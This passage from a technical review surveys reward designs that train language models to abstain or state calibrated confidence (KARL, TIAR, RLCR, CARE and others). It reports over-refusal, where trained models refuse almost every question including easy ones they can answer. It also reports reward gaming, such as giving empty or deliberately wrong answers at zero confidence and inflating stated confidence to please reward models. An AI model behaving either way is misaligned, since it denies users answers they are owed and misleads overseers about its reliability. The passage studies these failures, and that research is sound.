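KARL counts a question as answerable if at least one of the eight answers in a group is correct. If the policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, 57% of groups will meet this threshold. KARL then punishes refusals in those groups, although refusing is usually the better response to such a question.

The pushes towards refusing and answering differ in size, so the policy doesn't necessarily learn to guess. Suppose each sample has a 10% chance of being correct, a 25% chance of being a refusal and a 65% chance of being wrong. Averaged over all groups of eight, the refusals' advantages add up to about +1.4 per group from groups with no correct answer and −0.5 from the others, so the net push is still towards refusing. If the chance of a correct answer rises to 20% while the chance of a refusal stays the same, the sums become +0.6 and −0.8, and the policy learns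 to answer. In this example, KARL's threshold for answering is between a 10% and 20% chance of being correct, far below the fixed reward's 50%. This helps explain why KARL gives both more correct answers and more wrong ones.

The threshold also depends on how often the policy refuses, since a refusal uses up a sample that might have been correct. Suppose the policy gets a question right in 40% of its attempts. If it always answers, 2% of groups will contain no correct answer. If it refuses 80% of the time, 8% of its samples will be correct, and 51% of groups will contain no correct answer. KARL then rewards the refusals, which makes the next group less likely to contain a correct answer. A measurement taken during training is up to date, but it mixes what the policy knows with how willing it is to answer. Labels from before training don't have this problem if the model had to answer every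 question.

KARL's Llama model did worse with four samples per question than with eight, refusing 56.8% of Natural Questions and answering only 32.2% correctly. Sixteen samples gave about the same results as eight.

### Refusal rewards that depend on difficulty

KARL's rule is all or nothing, so seven correct answers in a group count the same as one. Two other methods from 2026 use a graded signal.

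*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from TruthRL's rewards and calculates p, the share of correct answers among a group's attempts, meaning the responses that aren't refusals. After GRPO has computed the advantages, it adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every refusal. The added term is +1 if all the attempts are wrong, 0 if half are correct and −1 if all are correct. Because p leaves out refusals, refusing more often doesn't in itself lower it.

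An early version of KARL used 1 − 2p as the reward for refusing. On hard questions this raised the group's mean reward, which weakened the training signal for the rare correct answers, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. KARL instead adjusts the advantage of refusals after it has been computed, so the advantages of correct and wrong answers don't change.

TIAR keeps the 50% bar but strengthens the training signal on both sides of it. In the earlier group with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two refusals, the advantage of a refusal rises from +0.71 to +1.37, while KARL makes it negative. TIAR therefore strengthens the incentive behind the abstention trap. Its gains were modest, and it beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets in a benchmark of questions that models should decline. Many of these questions are unanswerable for anyone because they are vague or rest on a false premise.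 Each result comes from a single run of 20 steps on 656 training questions.

In July, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, applied a graded reward to search agents, models that look things up several times before they answer. They estimate p, the chance of a correct answer to each question, with a version of the model that never refuses. A correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0, and a refusal earns

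1 − p^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. With γ at 1, refusing pays better than answering when p is below 50%. With γ at 0.2, their preferred value, the break-even point is about 25%.

Since p is estimated before this training, it can go out of date like any other early label. A second term partly corrects for this by comparing the share of refusals in each batch with the share that the estimates predict. If the policy refuses too often, the reward for refusing falls, possibly below the reward for an error. For example, if the estimates predict 30% refusals, then for a question with p at 0.1 and γ at 0.2, refusing becomes worse than a wrong answer once refusals reach about 49% of the batch. KARL is the only one of these methods that can discourage refusal in a group with no correct answer. But the second term corrects only the overall refusal rate,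 and doesn't identify which questions the policy has since learned to answer.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that require combining several facts. Before reinforcement learning, the agent was fine-tuned on examples of successful searches. With γ at 0.2, the trained agent answered 52.9% of questions correctly and refused 19.2%. Of the answers it gave, 66.2% were correct. When trained without a reward for refusing, it answered 55.2% of questions correctly and almost never refused.

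*REIN*, from August, is closer to KARL. It also checks whether any answer in the current group is correct, but it samples sixteen answers instead of eight. If none of the sixteen is correct, the true chance of a correct answer is below about 17% with 95% confidence. With KARL's eight samples, the limit is 31%. The larger group also makes it easier for a question to count as answerable. A question that the policy gets right 10% of the time counts as answerable in 81% of groups.

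REIN treats refusing an answerable question as worse than answering it wrongly, whereas KARL treats the two alike. REIN was trained on grade-school math problems rather than factual questions. On new problems of the same kind, Qwen2.5-7B trained with REIN answered 93.8% and got 90.6% of those right. A version trained without the reward for refusing answered everything and got 85.2% right. Both versions solved about 85% of all the problems, so the refusals replaced almost no correct answers. In a check that drew 64 new samples per problem, 82.6% of the refusals were for problems with no correct answer among the 64.

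### When refusal rewards collapse training

How easily a fixed reward makes a model refuse everything depends on the model. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and various rewards for refusing:

| Reward for refusing | Refusals, Granite (2 billion parameters) | Refusals, Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) |
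|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 100% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, but the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance. Zhang, Fan and colleagues found an even sharper change in their search agent. When it started reinforcement learning without fine-tuning on search examples, a fixed refusal reward of 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions, because an agent that can't yet find answers has little to gain by trying. After that fine-tuning, it refused only 23.9% of questions, even with a larger reward of 0.2.

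Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why a collapsed model stays collapsed. They represent the decision to answer by a number v that training adjusts. If a is the resulting probability of answering, the push on v is

a × (1 − a) × [average score for answering − β × (v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the starting value and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor a × (1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half of the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. It multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so the penalty's pull back towards the original model fades just as the policy approaches total refusal.

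The collapse can also look like progress, because when a model's answers lose points on average, its average reward rises to zero as it stops answering.

In their analysis, collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, different questions share the parameters that control refusal, and the model chooses between answering and refusing during training. The first condition held for Gao and colleagues' Llama model, which started with more wrong answers than correct ones on Natural Questions. After KARL's first stage, about 62% of its answers were correct, so answering every question now gained points on average under the fixed reward too. This may be the main reason the two stages work, and it suggests the fixed reward might also do well after such a first stage.

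Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. They measured how likely it was to answer 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data. Within ten training steps, the median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, although the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The model had learned to refuse hard questions and started refusing easy ones too. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

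These runs didn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a collapse can happen without GRPO's scaling. But the scaling causes another problem once answers are rare. In a group with seven refusals and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine. The size of the penalty therefore has no effect, and the bar for answering returns to 50%. This undermines the remedy of Kalai and colleagues if it's applied during training with GRPO, because a nine-point penalty is meant to set the bar at 90%. TruthRL and TIAR avoid this problem because their penalty for an error is already one point.

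Che and colleagues recommend removing refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c. Its reward is 2Y + 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. After training, software refuses whenever c is below a chosen threshold. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a probe of the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state a reliable confidence itself.

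## Training a model to state its own confidence

A model can write its confidence as a number, which can then be scored during training. Che and colleagues instead took confidence from a probe, while UAlign and FAITH supply it to the model as an input. A number is more flexible than FISCORE's "sure" and "unsure" because the user can choose the cut-off after training.

### The Brier reward

The best-known method is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons about the question, writes an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Apart from a bonus for the right format, the reward is

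reward = Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap between the number and the outcome is called the Brier score. The last column of the table gives the average reward for an answer with a 40% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
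| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |

The honest number, 0.4, earns the most. In general, if the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. Its average score is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A wrong answer scores at most zero and a correct one at least zero, so even a wrong answer given with low confidence can't outscore a correct one.

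The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states its true chance p of being right loses p × (1 − p) on average, which is 0.24 for a 40% chance but zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this penalty, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score, another common penalty, can favor deliberately wrong answers even when the reward includes the correctness term. A wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. In a guessing game designed to be uncertain, a model trained with the logarithmic score stopped making valid guesses, while one trained with the Brier score guessed correctly 34.4% of the time. On real questions, the model trained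 with the logarithmic score didn't collapse this way, but it was slightly less accurate than the one trained with RLCR.

Any particular answer is either right or wrong, but the model can't always tell which. The best it can do is state the share of correct answers among cases that look alike to it. In set B earlier (the same wrong answer ten times), every sample is penalized by q², so training pushes the confidence q towards zero. To state low confidence on a new question, the model still has to recognize that its answer resembles past errors.

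### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model states 0.9 for 60 answers, of which 45 are correct (75%), and 0.3 for 40 answers, of which 16 are correct (40%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.13.

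ECE doesn't measure whether a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is correct 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. The prompt includes the passages, but the researchers removed one or both of the necessary ones from two-thirds of the training questions to create uncertainty. The out-of-domain results are averages over six datasets of factual, scientific, commonsense and mathematical questions.

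| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain ECE | Out-of-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

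The model trained with right-or-wrong rewards has an ECE of 0.37, which is what we would expect if it always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Out-of-domain, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is much better than the other model's 0.46 but still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence in each different answer, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, which is impossible for probabilities of competing answers.

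The reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. Without the discussion, RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards was asked to discuss its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The low ECE on HotpotQA also depends on how strictly the answers are graded. Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, which gave an accuracy of 62.1%. An ECE of 0.03 means that the model's average stated confidence was within about three points of that figure. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) tested the released RLCR model on HotpotQA with a language model as judge and found an accuracy of 86.1%. If the two tests used similar questions, the model's average confidence was more than 20 points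 too low by the judge's standard. RLCR trains a model to predict whether the grader will accept its answer, so a grader that rejects correct answers for their wording also trains the model to understate its confidence.

### When the stated number doesn't change

RLCR works better on some models than others. With Qwen3-8B, it lowered ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for training with right-or-wrong rewards. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with a similar reward. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs involved little tuning, so they show only that the method can fail.

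*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely reason: reinforcement learning can only learn from confidence values that the model already samples. If a model always writes 0.9 or 0.95, training can't reward it for writing 0.5. KARL has the same difficulty with refusals.

Accuracy and calibration can also conflict. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident in its correct answers, the change that most improves accuracy also worsens calibration. One solution is to train them separately. Damani and colleagues tried this by starting from the model trained for accuracy and applying the Brier reward only to the discussion and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and ECE was 0.08, which suggests the model had learned roughly how often it was right.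 But AUROC was only 0.53, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Entropy as a training target

RLCR scores each stated confidence against whether the answer was correct. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the spread of sampled answers as the target. This tests what a model can learn from entropy more directly than UAlign's ablations, where entropy was one of two inputs.

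They sample several answers at a temperature of 1.0 and convert each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then build a table of the similarity between every pair of answers, scale it, and calculate its eigenvalues λ, which add up to one. The uncertainty score is the von Neumann entropy,

S = −Σ λ × ln λ.

If any two answers either mean the same thing or are unrelated, the eigenvalues are the shares of answers with each meaning, and S equals ordinary semantic entropy. S also accounts for partial similarity. Suppose a model answers "May 1945" five times and "1945" five times. The entropy is 0.69 if the two answers are treated as unrelated, but with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and S falls to 0.33.

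An entropy of 0.33 isn't a probability, so the next step, Platt scaling, converts it into one:

chance of being wrong = σ(A × S + B).

Jenane and colleagues choose A and B to fit a separate set of answers labeled right or wrong. The method therefore does need reference answers, but only to set two numbers. With invented values of A = 2 and B = −2, the earlier sets of ten answers would get these targets:

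| Set | Entropy | Target chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A: ten correct | 0 | 12% |
| B: ten with the same wrong answer | 0 | 12% |
| C: four correct, six with the same wrong answer | 0.67 | 34% |
| D: four correct, six different wrong answers | 1.75 | 82% |

The 12% can be right on average if about one in eight zero-entropy questions resembles set B. But scaling keeps the questions in the same order, so it can't correct cases that entropy ranks wrongly, such as sets B and D.

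Finally, the model reads each question with an answer it wrote earlier, reasons about its uncertainty and states a chance u of being wrong. GRPO rewards it with

1 − max(0.05, |u − target|),

so any number within five percentage points of the target gets the highest reward. Training never changes the answers. It adjusts an adapter that the system switches on only after the answer is complete, so accuracy can't fall.

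Jenane and colleagues compared this with a Brier reward based on correctness, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and tested out-of-domain performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Method | In-domain ECE | In-domain AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, reasoning first | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward from correctness | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
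| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Training with entropy as the signal taught the model to tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as training with correctness did. The model only has to judge finished answers here, and across many questions, low entropy usually goes with a correct answer. Entropy alone made the policy worse in the UAlign ablations, but those measured how many known questions the policy answered correctly.

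The large advantage in ECE is harder to attribute to entropy. The Brier reward is highest for a calibrated model, so the Brier model's in-domain ECE of 0.157 suggests that its training was incomplete. The entropy targets were also Platt-scaled. Applying the same scaling to the Brier model's stated confidence would leave its AUROC unchanged and probably lower its ECE, but Jenane and colleagues don't report this test.

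The GSM8K result could partly be luck, since a model can have a low ECE on a new dataset if its usual confidence happens to match its accuracy there. Damani and colleagues saw this on CommonsenseQA, where a model that stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer looked well calibrated because about 90% of them were correct.

Results from smaller models are less encouraging. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence to match the agreement among ten samples. The model's ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432, although the agreement scores themselves had an ECE of only 0.093. The same procedure with a target based on P(True) lowered the model's ECE to 0.050.

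*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a planned experiment on Gemma 3 4B failed because its filter had removed the low-confidence examples, leaving almost no variety in the targets. Without the filter, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA, though in effect it distinguished only two levels. Shuffling the targets among the questions lowered the AUROC to 0.50, so the model had learned from the targets themselves, not just the format.

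Agreement can also be the goal instead of a stand-in for correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state a confidence for each sentence that matches how consistently it would repeat that sentence. By this standard, the right confidence for set B is 100%. That number describes the model faithfully but would mislead a reader who took it as the chance that the answer is true, so the training also rewards accuracy and ordinary calibration. Scoring each sentence suits long answers better than giving a single number for the whole text.

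### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Many chatbots learn without reference answers, from a reward model trained on human preferences. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that these reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. A chatbot that states its own confidence can therefore raise its score just by claiming to be sure. UAlign's reward model also receives a confidence, but it comes from a separate predictor.

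Their test used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with one answer labeled as better. They added a prompt asking for confidence on a scale of 0 to 10, then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each answer. When they compared two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models gave the worse answer the higher reward much more often than without the confidence scores.

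Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One, called PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence. It minimizes

The model that scores answers can be trained to give a better answer a higher score when it is stated with high confidence, and a worse answer a higher score when it is stated with low confidence, by minimizing this loss: −log σ(score of better answer with high confidence − score of better answer with low confidence) − log σ(score of worse answer with low confidence − score of worse answer with high confidence).

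The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, gets a score r for the rest and calculates

reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average score) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the recent average is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 2 with full confidence and 1 with none, while an answer that scores 0.5 earns 0 with full confidence and 1 with none.

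Unlike the Brier score, neither remedy rewards stating the true probability. PPO-M only teaches the reward model to prefer high or low numbers. With PPO-C, the reward is linear in s, so the best confidence is always 0 or 10. At zero confidence, every answer receives the recent average, so improving a weak answer no longer raises the reward.

Both still reduced calibration error. These are the ECE values for Llama-3-8B when it answered without reasoning first:

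| Version | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 |
| PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 |
| PPO-C | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.349 |

Ordinary PPO improved calibration in these three tests, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO worsens it. ECE rose when the training prompts asked for a confidence and the reward model stayed the same. This makes sense because the reward model's bias toward high confidence numbers can affect training only if the answers contain such numbers. Accuracy with the two remedies was within about two points of ordinary PPO on these datasets. The remedies lowered the model's confidence on average but did little to make it higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.61 across all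 six test datasets.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including some of the highest-ranked. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

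Their remedy requires no retraining. They find the direction in the reward model's activations that separates doubtful from direct wording, then remove that component before the model calculates its score. This reduced the bias in all five models. A related correction for stated confidence levels had mixed results, measured by the correlation between the confidence that the reward model preferred and its own correctness. The correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the preference for high confidence evidently contained useful information. A weaker correction left the second model's correlation unchanged.

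Correcting a bias toward long answers could make this one worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing length encourages models to drop their expressions of doubt, so training would push them toward stating more confidence instead, but it doesn't test this directly.

### Ranking confidence across questions

For many uses, the order of the confidences matters more than their exact values. A company might let a model answer by itself as long as no more than 5% of those answers are wrong, and send the other questions to a person. Coverage at 5% risk measures the largest share of answers the company can accept, starting from the most confident, without exceeding that error rate.

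Rodriguez and Rohrbach train for this directly with a method called CARE. It pools 384 or more answers to different questions, finds the confidence threshold that gives the greatest coverage at each of seven error rates from 0% to 25%, and rewards each answer according to its distance from the threshold:

reward = ± (confidence − threshold)².

The sign is positive for correct answers at or above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and negative otherwise. The table shows an invented pool of six answers. If no errors are allowed, only the top two answers are acceptable, so the threshold is 0.9. If up to 25% of the answers can be wrong, the top five are acceptable because only one of them (20%) is wrong, so the threshold is 0.6.

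| Confidence | Answer | Reward, no errors allowed | Reward, 25% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Correct | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| 0.9 | Correct | 0 | +0.09 |
| 0.8 | Wrong | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| 0.7 | Correct | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| 0.6 | Correct | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Wrong | +0.16 | +0.01 |

Two other rewards encourage the model to spread its confidences across the whole range and to avoid repeating the same values. CARE also keeps a small Brier term and the rewards for correctness and format.

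RLCR scores each answer separately with a Brier reward, which is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that scoring answers separately pushes confidences towards 0 and 1, but this is true only of individual outcomes. CARE's threshold reward does push confidences to those extremes on average. One answer barely affects the threshold, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an average reward of (2p − 1) times a quantity that always increases with confidence. The best confidence would then be 1 if p is above 50% and 0 if it is below.

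The rewards for variety prevent this. If the confidences have to spread out, the model gets the most reward by giving the highest confidences to the answers most likely to be correct, which produces the desired ranking. The ablations fit this explanation. For models trained on math, removing the reward for spreading out cut in-domain coverage at 5% risk from 42.4% to 20.1%, and removing the threshold reward cut it to 16.3%. Removing the Brier term had little effect on coverage.

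The next table compares CARE with RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data and test | RLCR coverage at 5% risk | CARE coverage at 5% risk | RLCR AUROC | CARE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, in-domain | 0.8% | 42.4% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Math, out-of-domain | 4.9% | 15.9% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, in-domain | 34.7% | 74.7% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, out-of-domain | 12.3% | 23.6% | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Coverage improved far more than AUROC, especially on HotpotQA. One reason is that RLCR's model mostly writes round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. If it states 0.9 for half of its answers and 6% of those are wrong, its coverage at 5% risk is zero, because a threshold must accept all or none of them. With CARE's finer numbers, a threshold can accept some of those answers and reject the rest.

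On familiar questions, CARE's confidence scores are less reliable as probabilities than RLCR's. Even after a rescaling similar to Jenane and colleagues', CARE's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.02 for RLCR. On out-of-domain questions, CARE's ECE was equal or lower, but both methods had errors above 0.2. CARE therefore suits a system whose operator can set the threshold using labeled questions, while RLCR is better on familiar questions if people will read the score as a probability.

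The gains also vary between models. With Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model, CARE raised in-domain coverage at 5% risk from zero to 58.2% after training on HotpotQA, but only to 0.7% after training on math. Out-of-domain coverage for the HotpotQA version fell from 7.8% to 5.0%.

CARE is sensitive to its settings too. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that if the threshold rewards are too large relative to the reward for correctness, the model can learn to give terrible answers with zero confidence, much like the model trained on the Brier penalty alone. The pool of answers also has to be large and recent. Pools of 32 answers to a single question gave no coverage at 5% risk on math, and neither did pools of 5,000 or 10,000 that included answers from earlier in training, when the model's knowledge and confidence were different.

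## Tests of whether models act on confidence

A model can state an accurate confidence without using it to decide whether to answer. This matters for UAlign and FAITH, which rely on the model to respond to a signal in its prompt. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether confidence affects what models do, mostly using models that were not specifically trained to abstain.

### Measuring confidence before offering abstention

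Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. The experiment has four phases:

1. The model has to choose one of the four answers.
2. The same questions come with a fifth option, abstaining.
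3. The researchers alter the model's activations while it chooses among the five options.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated threshold.

The researchers measure confidence in phase 1, before the model has the option to abstain. They take the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer and rescale it, using another 1,000 questions, to bring it closer to actual accuracy. Unlike the confidence and entropy in UAlign, this measure doesn't use repeated sampling. The researchers also show the model its answer and ask it to choose one of ten verbal confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

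GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in phase 1. In phase 2, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Phase 1 confidence predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, wording or topic, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. Raising confidence by 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect) of 0.106.

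The confidence at which GPT-4o switches from abstaining to answering is also uncertain. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that it was equally likely to abstain or answer at a confidence of about 77%, but the coefficients of their simplest model give 56% (2.746/4.871).

The abstentions weren't very selective. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 63.7% in phase 1 to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer when it could abstain. If it kept its phase 1 answers to those questions, it had correctly answered roughly 60% of the questions it later declined. DeepSeek abstained on 82.0% of the questions, although it had answered 67.7% correctly in phase 1. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, which encouraged abstention, although every question had one.

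### Changing the activations

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal effect with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to the model's activations as it processes the prompt. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so they used it only on Gemma.

To build the vector, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and calculated

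margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining.

The researchers selected 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted the low average from the high one. Adding this difference to the model's activations should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. The table shows the effect of the strongest steering in each direction on 500 other questions. The shares of correct and wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracies.

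| Steering | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Steering had a large effect, so the activations it changes clearly influence abstention. But of the 59.5 extra answers per 100 questions, about 30 were correct and 29 were wrong. Steering changed how often the model answered much more than it changed which questions the model got right.

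It is less clear that the vector represents confidence in the answer. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the two groups of questions also differ in how close the model was to abstaining. The vector may partly encode a tendency to choose the fifth option.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given confidence. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any answer. The first explanation is therefore almost a restatement of the result.

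A follow-up experiment partly addresses this problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) steered Gemma 4 with a vector related to stated confidence, taken from activations recorded after the model had answered but before the prompt mentioned abstention. The steering still changed how often the model later abstained, which is harder to explain as a simple push towards one option.

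Both experiments change activations rather than a confidence value written in the prompt, so they can't show whether a policy trained like UAlign's uses the numbers it receives. Testing that would require shuffling the numbers, which Xue and colleagues didn't do.

### Following a stated threshold

In phase 4, the threshold varied from 0% to 100%. A model with 80% confidence that followed the instruction exactly would answer at every threshold below 80% and abstain at every threshold above it. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't switch at the right point. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half of the time when the threshold was 46%, Gemma when it was about 54%, and DeepSeek when it was 76%.

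DeepSeek switched between answering and abstaining close to the right point on average, but very gradually. Its fitted curve implies that, at 80% confidence, it would abstain 13% of the time with a threshold of zero and answer 35% of the time with a threshold of 100%.

The results also depend on the choice of models and prompts. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of phase 2 questions. Gemma barely responded to the phase 4 prompt that worked for the other models, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The experiment therefore shows that some models can use their confidence this way, but not that they do so reliably.

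### What stated confidence predicts

In phase 1, the verbal levels separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did. But they improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even when the analysis also included the probabilities.

In Kumaran's follow-up, the model first answers and states its confidence, and the prompt doesn't mention that it can abstain later. The model is then shown its answer again and chooses whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Kumaran calculated the AUROC of confidence for predicting this choice and subtracted its AUROC for predicting correctness. Across four models and two datasets, the median difference was +0.13 for the verbal levels and +0.02 for the answer probabilities.

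The difference alone doesn't prove much, because if a model abstained exactly when its stated confidence was below 50%, that confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. The rest still predicted abstention, but predicted correctness little better than chance. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness.

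Unless a model has been trained to tie its stated confidence to correctness, that confidence may predict whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is true. Sometimes it carries almost no information. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 out of 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

### Penalties that models ignore

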